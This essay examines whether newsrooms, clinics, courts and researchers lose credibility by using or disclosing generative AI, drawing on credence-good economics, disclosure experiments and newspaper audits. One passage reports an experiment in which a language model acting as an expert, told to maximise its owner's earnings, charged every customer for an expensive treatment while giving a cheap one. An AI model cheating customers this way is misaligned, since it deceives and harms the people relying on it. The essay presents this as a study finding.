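# Whether trusted institutions lose credibility when they use generative AI

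## Why people believe institutions they cannot check

Generative AI, software that writes text or makes images on request, now does part of the work of newsrooms, hospitals, courts and research groups. Suppose a patient writes to her doctor through the clinic's website to ask whether a new medicine is making her dizzy. A clear, kind reply arrives under the doctor's name, telling her to keep taking the tablets. An AI system drafted the reply, and the doctor edited it before sending it. Clinics have a practical reason to work this way. Olsen (2026) reports in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* that patient-written messages grew by 153% between 2020 and 2025.

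Does the patient believe the reply less once she learns how it was produced, and would she be right to? *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) tested replies of this kind on a patient panel at Duke University's health system. Panel members preferred the AI's text to the doctors' but were slightly less satisfied when a label named AI as the author. The same two questions apply to news reports, court rulings and scientific papers.

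### Credence goods

The patient has no good way to tell whether the advice was right. If the dizziness passes, it might have passed anyway, and if it stays, continuing the tablets may still have been the best course. Economists call a service like this a credence good, meaning one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives everyday examples of goods that buyers can judge sooner or later: everyone knows what petrol is, a shopper can inspect clothes before paying, and a drinker finds out about a wine by opening it.

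This kind of ignorance leaves room for cheating. A mechanic repairing a leaking car cooler can fit a gasket that will not hold, replace the whole cooler when a new gasket would have been enough, or fit a gasket and charge for a new cooler. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, review the evidence on how often experts cheat in these ways. In one field experiment, a patient who needed no dental work visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 recommended treatment.

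Each of the four institutions is a trusted intermediary, which means people rely on it to vouch for claims they cannot check themselves. Medicine is the standard example, but the other three play much the same role. A newspaper reader cannot sit in on the cabinet meeting that a reporter describes. Someone who loses a lawsuit can read the judgment but cannot see whether the judge weighed the evidence carefully, and an appeal only means relying on other judges. Someone reading about a drug trial cannot rerun it.

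The economists' models of car repair don't fit institutions perfectly. Some news is easy to check, such as a football score or tomorrow's weather, and a salaried judge gains nothing from a wrong ruling, whereas the mechanic in the models profits from a needless repair. But like the mechanic's customers, people who rely on a court know less than the expert, so they need some basis other than inspection for believing what they are told.

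### What belief rests on

People who cannot check an institution's claims rely mainly on its record, the effort and skill visible in its work, and the knowledge that someone answers for its errors. Generative AI affects some of these more than others.

Of the signs people use to judge institutions they cannot check, generative AI most weakens visible effort. A careful letter has long suggested a careful writer because it took time to write, but a sign that is easy to fake is weak evidence. Psychologists call the habit of judging quality by effort the effort heuristic. Sultana, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Struggle Premium*, asked 70 university students about creative works and found that videos of the process and records of time spent made the works seem more authentic and valuable, even when AI had made them. The sample is small, and findings about art may not apply to fields such as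 medicine. Still, the heuristic suggests that some of the distrust of AI may come from a general tendency to value work less when it took less effort. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) set out to test this explanation among people who make creative work.

The best evidence that AI weakens this signal comes from hiring. In April 2023 the online labour market Freelancer.com gave some of its workers a tool that wrote cover letters. Employers could not see who had used it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer then fell by 52%. The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool, so workers who still tailored their own letters lost much of the benefit. On the same platform, Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that before the tool, more time spent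 on an application went with better tailoring, but among applications written with the tool, more time went with worse tailoring.

Research on scientific publishing suggests that a reviewer who took polished prose as a sign of solid work would have been misled by AI-assisted papers. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 2.1 million preprints, papers that scientists post before peer review. More complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among preprints with no sign of AI assistance, but a worse chance among AI-assisted ones. Their detector reads only abstracts and makes mistakes, and the papers date from before mid-2024, when the models were much weaker than they are now.

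A record is harder to fake. The Freelancer employers seem to have thought so, since the correlation between their replies and workers' reputation scores rose by 22% as the letters became less informative. An old institution with a good name may therefore keep its credibility better than a new one. But a record is evidence about the way of working that earned it, so a newspaper's fifty years of careful reporting are weaker evidence about articles that software now drafts. The wish to keep a good name also doesn't reliably make experts honest. In an undercover study of car repair that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe, mechanics charged a lower diagnosis fee to a customer who hinted at coming back, but there was no sign that they did fewer needless repairs.

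The remaining reason to believe an institution is that someone answers for its errors, and here the experiments are more encouraging. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) built a small market with real money. Each customer had a problem that was equally likely to be big or small, but did not know which. Solving it paid 10 units, and a customer who stayed away kept 1.6. The expert knew the size of the problem and could use a treatment that cost 6 and solved either kind, or one that cost 2 and solved only the small kind. With no rules in force, the expert could charge for the more expensive treatment whichever one the customer got. Under those conditions, 66% of customers approached an expert when the experts were human, and between 44% and 50% did when the experts were copies of a language model playing on behalf of a person who would collect the earnings. When Erlei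 added a rule that obliged the expert to solve the problem, about 78% approached, whether the expert was human or AI.

The model set its own prices, so part of the original gap may come from those prices rather than from distrust. The liability rule was also absolute, unlike real liability. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer rate liability the most dependable of the remedies they review, but they warn that it works less well in medicine, because good treatment sometimes fails, so a bad outcome does not prove bad care.

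Using AI does not formally remove this accountability. A doctor who signs an AI draft is still responsible for it, as is a judge who signs a ruling. But a patient cannot see whether the doctor read the draft closely or approved it with little scrutiny. Much therefore depends on human review, in which a named or accountable person checks AI output before anyone uses it.

### Credibility and trustworthiness

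Credibility is how far an audience believes a source, as ratings or behaviour show. Trustworthiness is how reliable the source in fact is. The two can come apart in either direction, as the doctor's replies illustrate:

| | Patients believe the replies | Patients doubt the replies |
|---|---|---|
| **The replies are reliable** | They follow good advice | They ignore good advice, or pay for a second opinion they did not need |
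| **The replies are unreliable** | They follow bad advice | They look elsewhere and avoid the harm |

News that AI drafted the replies may lead patients who trusted them to stop. That is a loss if the replies are trustworthy and a gain if they are not. In an interview for the Holberg Prize's *What ought we do?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill said, "Trustworthiness is more important than trust."

The people who avoided the AI in Erlei's market had judged it correctly. The model had instructions to earn as much as possible for its owner, and with no rule to stop it, it gave every customer the cheap treatment and charged the higher price. Most of the human experts treated customers fairly, though roughly 30% intended to cheat at least one.

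In the Duke study, readers gave the same text a lower score when the label named AI, so the text cannot explain the drop. The lower score may still have been reasonable, because a label can be a fair clue to things the reader cannot see, such as how carefully anybody checked the facts. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reported that articles a detection program flagged as AI-generated, meaning mainly produced by AI, were 8.2 times more likely to contain invented claims than articles it judged to be human work. A reader who discounted the flagged articles without opening them would have been right on average, though unfair to some of them.

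A fall in trust does not by itself show whether an institution has become less reliable or the public has made a mistake. Researchers have to measure the quality of the institution's work separately to find out, and most studies of trust do not.

### How researchers measure trust

In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, 72% said it was extremely or very important that a healthcare provider tell them about using AI (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). The survey is a good description of what Americans say they want, but it cannot show how patients react to disclosure, because the researchers did not tell any patients that AI had been used in their care. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, raised an older worry that what people tell pollsters may not match how they act, since people who say they distrust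 hospital consultants still get cross when their operations are delayed.

Researchers use vignette experiments to find causes. Randomly assigned groups judge short invented scenarios that differ in one feature, so a difference in ratings larger than chance would produce must come from that feature. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) showed 647 people an email. They told some that the sender had written it, some that AI had, and some that it could be either, and they told the rest nothing about AI.

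A conjoint experiment varies several features at once. People might choose between two imaginary doctors who differ in years of practice, waiting time, use of AI and whether they check its drafts. From many such choices, the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters, and so whether patients care more about AI use than about, say, an extra week's wait. Conjoint and vignette studies are both limited because respondents have nothing at stake, and the question itself may prompt some to consider AI when they would never have thought of it otherwise.

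Field experiments, such as the visit to 180 dentists, avoid this by changing something in real life and watching what happens. A field experiment on AI might add a notice to a random half of a clinic's real messages and record which patients followed the advice. Erlei's market falls in between, with real payments in an artificial setting. The Freelancer study has real employers but no random assignment, so Cui and colleagues had to compare workers with and without the tool, before and after its launch, and assume that both groups' outcomes would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

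In the Duke study, readers' average satisfaction was 0.13 points lower on a 5-point scale under an AI label than under a label naming the doctor. The average would fall by that much if 13 in every 100 readers rated the reply one step lower and the rest did not change their ratings. Under the AI label, 78% of readers were satisfied, compared with 82% under the human one. The margin of error ran from 0.05 to 0.22 points, so the effect is probably real, but it is small even at the upper end.

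Because scales differ, researchers often convert such results into standard deviations (s.d.), which measure how much answers vary between people. If answers follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.2 s.d. takes the average person from the middle of the comparison group to about its 42nd percentile, a drop of 0.5 s.d. to the 31st, and a drop of 0.8 s.d. to the 21st. Zhu and Molnar chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of 0.4 s.d., which they class as medium, but a study of that size could easily miss a much smaller one. The same drop in points is also larger in s.d. when people agree more. A fall of 0.13 points is 0.13 s.d. if the standard deviation is one point, but 0.26 s.d. if it is half a point.

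### Adoption, disclosure and exposure

Studies of trust often mix together what happens when an institution adopts AI, when it discloses that it has, and when someone else reveals it, though these events have different effects.

Institutions use AI far more than people realize. According to the American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), 81% of US physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) points out that the 81% includes 9% who were unsure which uses their practice had. Excluding them leaves 72%, still far above the 16% of patients in the Pew survey who said that their providers had used AI. Another 37% said their providers had not, and 46% did not know. Newspapers look similar. The audit of American papers flagged about 9% of articles from the summer of 2025 as partly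 or fully AI-generated, and a manual review of 200 flagged articles found almost no disclosure by writers or publishers.

Adoption can make the work better or worse, but it cannot change what an audience believes while the audience is unaware of it. In principle people might grow suspicious of everything. Zhu and Molnar write down what a sensible reader would do with a message of unknown origin:

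*I*<sub>U</sub> = *p*<sub>H</sub> *I*<sub>H</sub> + *p*<sub>AI</sub> *I*<sub>AI</sub>

Here *I*<sub>H</sub> is the reader's impression of someone known to have written the message, *I*<sub>AI</sub> is the impression of someone known to have used AI, and each *p* is the probability of that case. As AI becomes more common, the impression *I*<sub>U</sub> should move closer to the lower of the two. But readers who were told nothing about AI rated the sender almost exactly as if a person had written every word, although 46% of the participants had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks.

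Disclosure is the source's own statement that it used AI. The disclosure penalty is the fall in trust which that statement causes, compared with the same work without it. At Duke, scores were 0.13 points lower with the AI label than with a label naming the doctor, but only 0.09 points lower than with no label, so the disclosure penalty was 0.09 points.

Exposure happens when someone else reveals AI use that the source did not disclose, and the resulting fall in trust is the exposure penalty. The audience then learns both that AI did some of the work and that the institution kept quiet about it. A patient who reads "drafted with AI" at the foot of a message learns only that AI was used. Many experiments fall between these two cases. In Zhu and Molnar's study, the researchers told readers about the AI, so the sender had neither disclosed its use nor tried to hide it.

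## How saying that AI was used lowers trust

The Duke patients rated messages, but an institution also needs to know how disclosure affects trust in the sender. Schilke and Reimann (2025) tested this in 13 experiments, reported in *The Transparency Dilemma*. In every experiment, people trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not.

More than 5,000 people took part, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. They judged professors, supervisors, analysts, designers, investment funds and others. In *I Use AI at Work*, an article for the Mexican business school EGADE, the two researchers explain that the work ranged from routine emails to estimates of tax refunds.

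### The size of the drop

According to Glessmer (2025), an academic who summarised the paper, students in one experiment trusted a professor less when the professor disclosed using AI to grade a test than when the professor mentioned a teaching assistant or said nothing about help. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, puts the drop at 16%. In another experiment, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisement disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. These percentages describe levels of trust rather than numbers of people, so the 16% drop may mean that many students each trusted the professor a little less.

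The grading experiment is especially useful because it compares AI with a teaching assistant. Professors who admit to handing tests to either one are doing less of the grading themselves, but students minded the assistant less. Something about AI in particular must therefore explain part of the drop in trust.

Trust fell even when people were told that AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had reviewed what it produced. It also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and even when the audience already knew about the AI. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) likewise found an "AI penalty" both for messages that AI had written entirely and for messages that people had written with its help. Every kind of disclosure tested lowered trust, though not necessarily by the same amount.

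Schilke told Ober that trust fell furthest when a third party revealed the AI use, for example after running the work through an AI detector, and fell less when users disclosed it themselves. Long (2025), in *The disclosure dilemma*, found a similar trade-off in an experiment with 1,500 people on public health messages. Disclosing AI use at the start made the message less credible, and readers retained 17% less of the information, but the institution kept its credibility. Readers who learned about the AI use only afterwards trusted the source substantially less. Readers who were never told about it did not suspect it.

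### The role of legitimacy

Schilke and Reimann explain the disclosure penalty through perceived legitimacy, the audience's sense that a way of working is proper for the role. People assume that a professor grades work personally. When a professor discloses using AI, they notice that this assumption is wrong and question whether the practice is acceptable. If they decide it isn't, they feel less sure what else the professor might do, and they trust the professor less. If the professor says nothing, they keep assuming that a human did the grading. Disclosure should earn some credit for honesty, but according to Glessmer's summary, people lose much more trust by breaking the rules of a role than they gain by following them.

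Three of the 13 experiments tested this chain, using several designs. The common way to test such a chain is mediation analysis. Researchers measure both legitimacy and trust, then split the total effect of disclosure on trust, *c*, into two parts:

*c* = *c*′ + *ab*

Here *a* is the change in perceived legitimacy that disclosure causes. The term *b* is the difference in trust between people who read the same statement but whose legitimacy ratings are one point apart. Their product is the part of the effect on trust that runs through legitimacy, and *c*′ is the rest. Suppose disclosure lowers legitimacy by half a point, and each point of legitimacy goes with 0.8 points of trust. Legitimacy then accounts for a drop of 0.4 points in trust.

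The evidence for *b* is weaker than the evidence for *a*. Participants are randomly assigned to read the disclosure, so *a* is a causal estimate, but their opinions about legitimacy are not randomly assigned. A student who has come to distrust the professor may call the grading illegitimate as a result, or may think the professor is lazy and rate both trust and legitimacy lower. The calculation would give the same result in either case. A stronger test would change legitimacy directly, perhaps by telling half the students that the university encourages AI grading, and then check whether the trust penalty shrinks.

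Schilke and Reimann's 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, divides legitimacy into three judgments: whether people normally do the job this way (typicality), whether the person is dedicated and takes responsibility (commitment), and whether the work sincerely reflects the person's own judgment (authenticity). The researchers first asked 130 Americans to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. The 76 who thought something was inappropriate then explained why. Some said that the practice was unusual, others that the acquaintance was taking the easy route or that the process had become insincere.

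Those answers match the three judgments well, but partly because of how the questions were worded. The question about moral legitimacy defined it as actions being "the right things to do and sincere", which helps explain why people wrote about sincerity. The analysis also left out the 54 people who saw no problem.

In their next, more informative experiment, Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a co-worker. Half saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the rest saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it. The drop was 0.46 s.d., or 15%, which is close to the percentage drops in the earlier experiments. With so few people, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.87 s.d., but a replication found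 the same pattern.

Disclosing AI use lowered judgments of typicality, commitment and sincerity. Schilke and Reimann think people first notice that something is unusual, and only then question the director's commitment and sincerity. Consistent with this, typicality had almost no independent link to trust once the model included the other two judgments. But the researchers measured these judgments without manipulating them, and they warn that the experiment cannot establish the order.

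Taken alone, perceived commitment accounted for a drop of 0.63 points in trust, more than the total drop of 0.43. By the formula above, *c*′ must then be about +0.20, meaning that among people who thought the director equally committed, those who saw the disclosure trusted him slightly more. This difference may be the missing credit for honesty, or it may be chance.

A dismissal letter is also a harsh test, because many people think an employer owes a dismissed worker some personal attention. Participants were judging a stranger, and Schilke and Reimann say their results may not carry over to established relationships, which is what a patient has with a family doctor or a subscriber with a newspaper.

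### Rival explanations

Legitimacy is not the only plausible reason for the penalty. People may take AI use as a sign of laziness or poor skill, they may think it unfair, or they may simply expect AI to make mistakes. These explanations lead to different expectations:

| If the main cause is... | Then the penalty should... |
|---|---|
| Low legitimacy | Shrink where AI is a normal part of the job |
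| Low effort or skill | Shrink when the person shows effort or ability |
| Unfairness | Grow with the unearned advantage, even if the work is perfect |
| Doubt about accuracy | Disappear among people who think the AI is accurate |

Doubt about accuracy clearly affects how people feel about AI itself. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, of 163 comparisons of people's preferences for AI and for humans. It attributes these preferences to how capable the AI seems and how much the task calls for personal treatment. The meta-analysis itself, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), estimates the preference for humans at 0.50 standard deviations outside the conditions that favour AI.

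Doubts about AI's accuracy do not fully explain why people trust AI users less. Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use lowered trust less among people who believed AI was accurate, but still lowered it. They also report that people trusted a human who disclosed AI use even less than an AI system doing the same task alone. If people worried only about the AI's errors, putting a person in charge should not have reduced their trust.

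There is stronger evidence that people read AI use as a sign of low effort or skill. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people. People who used AI at work expected others to think them less competent and less motivated, and others did. An earlier summary of the research, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), reports that participants rated employees who got help from AI as lazier, less diligent and less competent than employees who got help elsewhere or had none. Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* adds that participants judged AI users more harshly even than people who used other software.

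Data from social media and advertising also suggest that perceived effort matters. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2025) found that TikTok users engaged less with content that carried an AI disclosure. Users thought the creators had made less effort and felt less connected to them. Signs of greater effort reduced the effect. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* reports on eight advertising studies, some using data from Meta, in which disclosure lowered the share of people who clicked by 2.23 percentage points. The effect was stronger for handmade products and weaker when the advertisement promoted the efficiency of machines.

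The effort and legitimacy explanations are hard to separate, partly because Schilke and Reimann's notion of commitment includes effort. Evidence that people think AI users are lazy therefore fits both. The explanations differ mainly on whether the loss of trust will last. If people object to AI because it is unusual, the loss should fade as AI becomes routine, and Schilke and Reimann think it may. If people object because AI saves work, familiarity may not help much, since everyone will know how little work using it takes.

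### Paying to punish AI users

The unfairness of using AI is easiest to see when the user gains from it. Niszczota and Grützner (2026) tested whether people would give up their own money to punish AI users in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*. They first paid people in the UK to count emojis in five pictures, with a 20p bonus for each correct answer. Some had no access to a language model, while others could press a button to see an answer from Google's Gemini. The researchers used only pictures whose emojis Gemini had counted correctly.

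A representative sample of 491 people in the UK could then pay to reduce the counters' bonuses. Each had 40p, and every penny they spent destroyed 5p of a counter's bonus and gained them nothing. Every counter they judged had a perfect score and had earned the full £1, so doubts about accuracy could not explain any punishment. Participants saw how often some counters had actually used the model, but for others they saw only what the person had reported.

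| Answers taken from the model | Share of bonus destroyed, actual use shown | Share of bonus destroyed, use self-reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Some people destroy money in games like this for no clear reason, and counters who never had access to the model lost about 10% of theirs. Those who used it for every answer lost 36%, although the rules allowed it. Losses rose steadily with use, which fits the unfairness explanation, since heavier users did less work for the same pay. It also fits the effort explanation, because participants who thought the AI users were lazier destroyed more of those users' money. The experiment is better at ruling out inaccuracy as the reason than at distinguishing unfairness from effort.

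Participants paid real money to punish reliance on the model, but destroying 36% of a £1 bonus cost them about 7p, and the median participant destroyed only 20% even for full reliance. Counting emojis is also quite different from writing a doctor's letter. A patient isn't competing with the doctor for a bonus and mostly wants good advice, so resentment at an easy reward may matter less.

In the top row of the table, people who *reported* never using the model lost slightly more than people whose actual non-use was shown, presumably because some participants did not believe the reports. A newspaper that truthfully says it uses no AI might meet the same suspicion. But the effect was small, and Niszczota and Grützner found no statistically clear difference between self-declared non-users and people who had no access to the model. The counters also had no option to stay silent, and participants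 saw their denials alongside other people's admissions, which may have made the denials look more suspicious than they would in ordinary life.

### Who minds less

When Schilke and Reimann pooled their experiments, they found a smaller loss of trust among people who viewed technology favourably and among those who thought AI accurate. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025), they say that a positive view of technology reduced the effect only slightly. Familiarity with AI and frequent use of it made no detectable difference, so even people who often used AI trusted others less for using it.

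Other experiments suggest that people who use AI are more forgiving. In the emoji study, regular users of language models raised their punishment less steeply as reliance on AI grew, though a general liking for technology made no difference. In a hiring task with money at stake, Reif and colleagues found that participants who did not use AI hired AI users at a lower rate. The studies measured different things, from trust to money destroyed, so they do not directly contradict one another. But the penalty may not disappear once most people use AI.

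*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) took several remedies from earlier research and tested them on readers of creative writing, but the penalty for disclosing AI use persisted. Those readers cared about authenticity, which may matter less in a weather report or a blood test.

### Meta-analyses and null results

A much larger body of research compares people's reactions to AI and to humans. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people. On average, consumers responded 0.21 standard deviations less favourably to AI, but the results varied so widely that a new study could easily find the opposite. The gap was 0.42 standard deviations in research from 2015 to 2019 and 0.12 in research from 2020 onwards. This trend shows that attitudes to AI can change quickly, but not that the disclosure penalty is shrinking,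 because the studies mostly concern AI products and services rather than people who admit to using AI.

Some experiments find that labels have little or no effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans policy messages and told some of them that an expert AI model had written the text. They found that the messages were about as persuasive with that label as with one naming a human expert or with no label. *From AI labels to trust* found that a label made AI-generated videos seem less authentic but did not directly reduce trust or people's willingness to share them.

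These results may be compatible with Schilke and Reimann's because a reader can accept an argument and still think less of whoever sent it. Persuasion depends partly on the reasons in the text, which a label leaves unchanged. But this can't fully explain the findings, because disclosure in Long's experiment hurt people's views of the message but not of the institution. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also found an effect on how people judged the content, but few other effects.

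The countries studied are another limit. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reviews the main disclosure experiments and notes that their samples were American, Dutch and British. It also notes that disclosure had both positive and negative effects in advertising.

### Does the experiment create the effect?

The main objection to all this research is that vignettes prompt people to think about AI. A participant who reads a few sentences about a stranger, one of which mentions AI, may reasonably conclude that the AI is supposed to matter. A real patient may never notice a line about AI at the bottom of a message.

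There is good evidence that a study's design affects its result. Zehnle and colleagues argue that resistance to AI is often an artifact of how researchers study it. In their data, the gap between the AI and human versions was 0.38 standard deviations when each participant saw both, which makes the contrast obvious, and 0.19 when each saw only one. *Not all AI is created equal* also reports smaller effects overall in more realistic studies, although the few results from field settings were no smaller than the rest.

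*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb profiles, all written by humans, and attributed some to AI. This lowered trust only when readers believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. The effect of an AI label can therefore depend on what readers expect.

Still, attention alone cannot explain the penalty. Mentioning a teaching assistant also draws attention to who did the grading, but it lowered trust in the professor less than mentioning AI did. Schilke and Reimann found a penalty even when people already knew about the AI. In the emoji experiment, the results held when Niszczota and Grützner looked only at each participant's first set of decisions, before participants had made repeated comparisons. TikTok users, who were not being asked about trust, also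 engaged less with content that disclosed AI use. And readers who now expect a mixture of human and AI work resemble the group in the Airbnb experiment that did react to the label.

The objection therefore casts more doubt on the size of the penalty than on its existence. Drops of 16% to 20% are a better estimate of the effect of a doctor telling a patient about AI face to face than of a notice that most patients scroll past.

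## Why AI use often goes undisclosed and what happens when it is found

If disclosing AI use lowers trust, a source may prefer to keep quiet. But Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls furthest when someone else reveals the AI use. Whether a source loses less trust by disclosing or by keeping quiet therefore depends mainly on how likely it is to be found out.

### When concealment pays

Suppose a newspaper has used AI to write an article and cares only about keeping its readers' trust. Call the disclosure penalty *d*, the exposure penalty *e*, and the probability that somebody exposes undisclosed AI use *q*. A paper that discloses loses *d* for certain. A paper that conceals loses *e* if somebody finds out and nothing if nobody does, so on average it loses *q* times *e*. Concealment therefore costs less trust when

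*qe* < *d*

Suppose, using invented figures, that a paper loses 0.5 points if it discloses its AI use and 1.2 points if it conceals it and is exposed. Although the penalty for exposure is more than twice as large, the paper still does better to conceal its AI use unless it puts the chance of exposure, *q*, above 0.5 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.42.

Repeated AI use is harder to hide than a single use. If the paper publishes 50 AI-written articles a year, each with an independent 2% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is about 64%. The paper would then be better off disclosing its AI use once, in a standing notice, if doing so lost it the same 0.5 points. But an editor who decides about one article at a time may consider only the 2% chance that the article will be exposed.

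Many editors value honesty for its own sake, and some sources are legally required to disclose AI use, so the rule describes a temptation that not everyone gives in to.

### What silence should tell readers

The rule assumes that readers fully trust a source that says nothing about AI. Readers who know that many sources use AI and few disclose it might trust such a source less. Suppose 40% of sources use AI and a tenth of those disclose it. Out of every 100 sources, 4 disclose their AI use, 36 use AI without disclosing it and 60 don't use it. Of the 96 sources that say nothing, 36 (37.5%) use AI.

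If readers reduced their trust in proportion to that chance, every silent source would lose 37.5% of 0.5 points, or about 0.19, before anyone exposed any AI use. Because silence would then reduce trust too, concealment would benefit a source only when *q* was below about 0.31. The 60 sources that had not used AI would also lose 0.19 points.

Economists have a stronger version of this argument, known as unravelling, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. Imagine five clinics with quality scores from 1 to 5, each of which can publish proof of its score for free. If none of them publish, patients assume each clinic has the average score, 3, so the clinics with a 4 and a 5 gain by publishing. Patients then know that the remaining clinics have a 1, 2 or 3 and assume a 2, which gives the clinic with a 3 a reason to publish. The clinic with a 2 then publishes for the same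 reason. Only the worst clinic has nothing to gain, so patients can infer that a clinic that stays silent has the lowest score.

This argument fails for AI use because it is so hard for a newspaper to prove that it used none. A reporter can produce notes and drafts, but they don't show that no paragraph ever went through a chatbot. If proof were easy, newspapers that used no AI would provide it, and readers would conclude that all the others had used it. Instead, non-users keep quiet or make claims that nobody can check, so readers can't tell them apart from AI users.

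It can be hard to settle whether a writer used AI. In November 2026, readers ran a New York Times opinion essay through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, and it attributed more than 70% of the essay to AI. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?* that the essay's author denies using AI at all. If the denial is true, the author has no obvious way to prove it.

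Denying AI use does not seem to help much either. In Long's experiment on public health messages, readers found posts with an explicit denial about as credible as posts that did not mention AI.

Unravelling also needs an audience that treats silence as suspicious, and readers mostly don't yet. Long's participants did not suspect AI when nobody mentioned it, and neither did the people who read the emails in Zhu and Molnar's study. For now, a source that conceals AI use is closer to the first example, in which silence carries no penalty.

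### Penalties and shared blame

One way to make concealment less attractive is to punish it. Meta and YouTube already require creators to label some AI content, and Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, modelled how creators respond to such rules. Creators in the model can work without AI, use AI and label it, or use AI and conceal it. AI content is worth *v* to viewers who don't know its origin, but only a fraction *f* of that once it carries a label. A detector catches concealed AI with probability *β*. Viewers then value the content even less, at *fkv*, where *k* is below 1, and the platform imposes a penalty *p*. Concealment pays when

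*β*(*fkv* − *p*) + (1 − *β*)*v* > *fv*

This is a more detailed version of the simple rule. The disclosure penalty is *v* − *fv*, the exposure penalty is *v* − *fkv* + *p*, and the probability of exposure is *β*.

In their examples, Wu and colleagues assume a detector that is right 60% of the time and set *k* at 0.8. With those values and no penalty, creators conceal their AI use whenever a label would leave their content with less than about 77% of its value. A penalty equal to a fifth of the content's value lowers that threshold to 54%, so fewer creators conceal it.

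Wu and colleagues found that mandatory disclosure raises a platform's profit only when AI content is moderately good and moderately cheaper to make. While AI is fairly weak, a high penalty for nondisclosure is the most profitable. Once AI is good enough to displace human work, the most profitable penalty is zero, because catching people only makes valuable content less attractive. Enforcement may therefore weaken just as AI use becomes common if it is left to a business that earns money from the content.

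The model fits newspapers and hospitals poorly because it assumes that viewers never grow suspicious of unlabelled content, however common AI becomes. It also assumes that creators who did not use AI can clear themselves through a free appeal that always reaches the right answer, an option the New York Times contributor lacks. The model is a poor fit for courts and medical regulators too, because they aren't trying to maximise advertising revenue.

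Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, models the choice facing a team of economists who have used AI for a paper. Nobody catches anyone in this model. The authors weigh the discomfort of hiding the truth against the stigma of admitting it, and each author gains from disclosure when

*b* > (*s*/*n*)(1 − *r*)

Here *b* is the personal downside of not disclosing AI use, *s* is the reputational loss for an author known to have used AI, *n* is the number of authors, and *r* is the probability readers assign to AI use when a paper doesn't mention it. Stigma is divided by *n* because readers can't tell from a statement such as "we used AI" which author did. It also shrinks as *r* rises, because authors whom readers already suspect lose less reputation by disclosing.

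With the 37.5% suspicion from the earlier example and *s* set at 1, a solo author discloses only if *b* is above 0.63. At the same level of suspicion, a team of three discloses if *b* is above 0.21. In the full model, suspicion and the number of teams that disclose depend on each other. Fourie shows that the two settle at a single cutoff for each team size, and only teams with a *b* above it disclose. The cutoff falls as teams grow, so larger teams should disclose more often.

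Among 16,300 economics working papers issued since the start of 2023, solo papers disclosed AI use more often than papers by teams of any size, contrary to the prediction that larger teams would disclose more. The difference disappeared when Fourie compared papers by the same economist, but larger teams still did not disclose more often. One possible reason, Fourie suggests, is that a bigger team contains more people who might object to disclosing. The test is weak because most of the useful variation comes from the equivalent of about four of the 24 series of papers in the study.

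Fourie also found that when economists disclosed using AI in a paper, the paper was about five pages longer than their other papers, and they thanked more research assistants. A reader who took the disclosure as a sign of laziness would probably have been wrong about these papers, though length doesn't measure quality and economists may simply mention AI more often on ambitious projects.

### How much AI use goes undisclosed

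The clearest evidence of undisclosed AI use in journalism comes from the audit of American newspapers, which ran 186,507 online articles from 1,528 newspapers through the AI detector Pangram. It flagged about 9% of them, classing 57% of those as AI-generated and the rest as a mixture of human and AI writing. The researchers then checked 200 flagged articles by hand, each from a different newspaper. Only seven carried a disclosure by the author, and 186 of the 200 newspapers had no public policy on AI.

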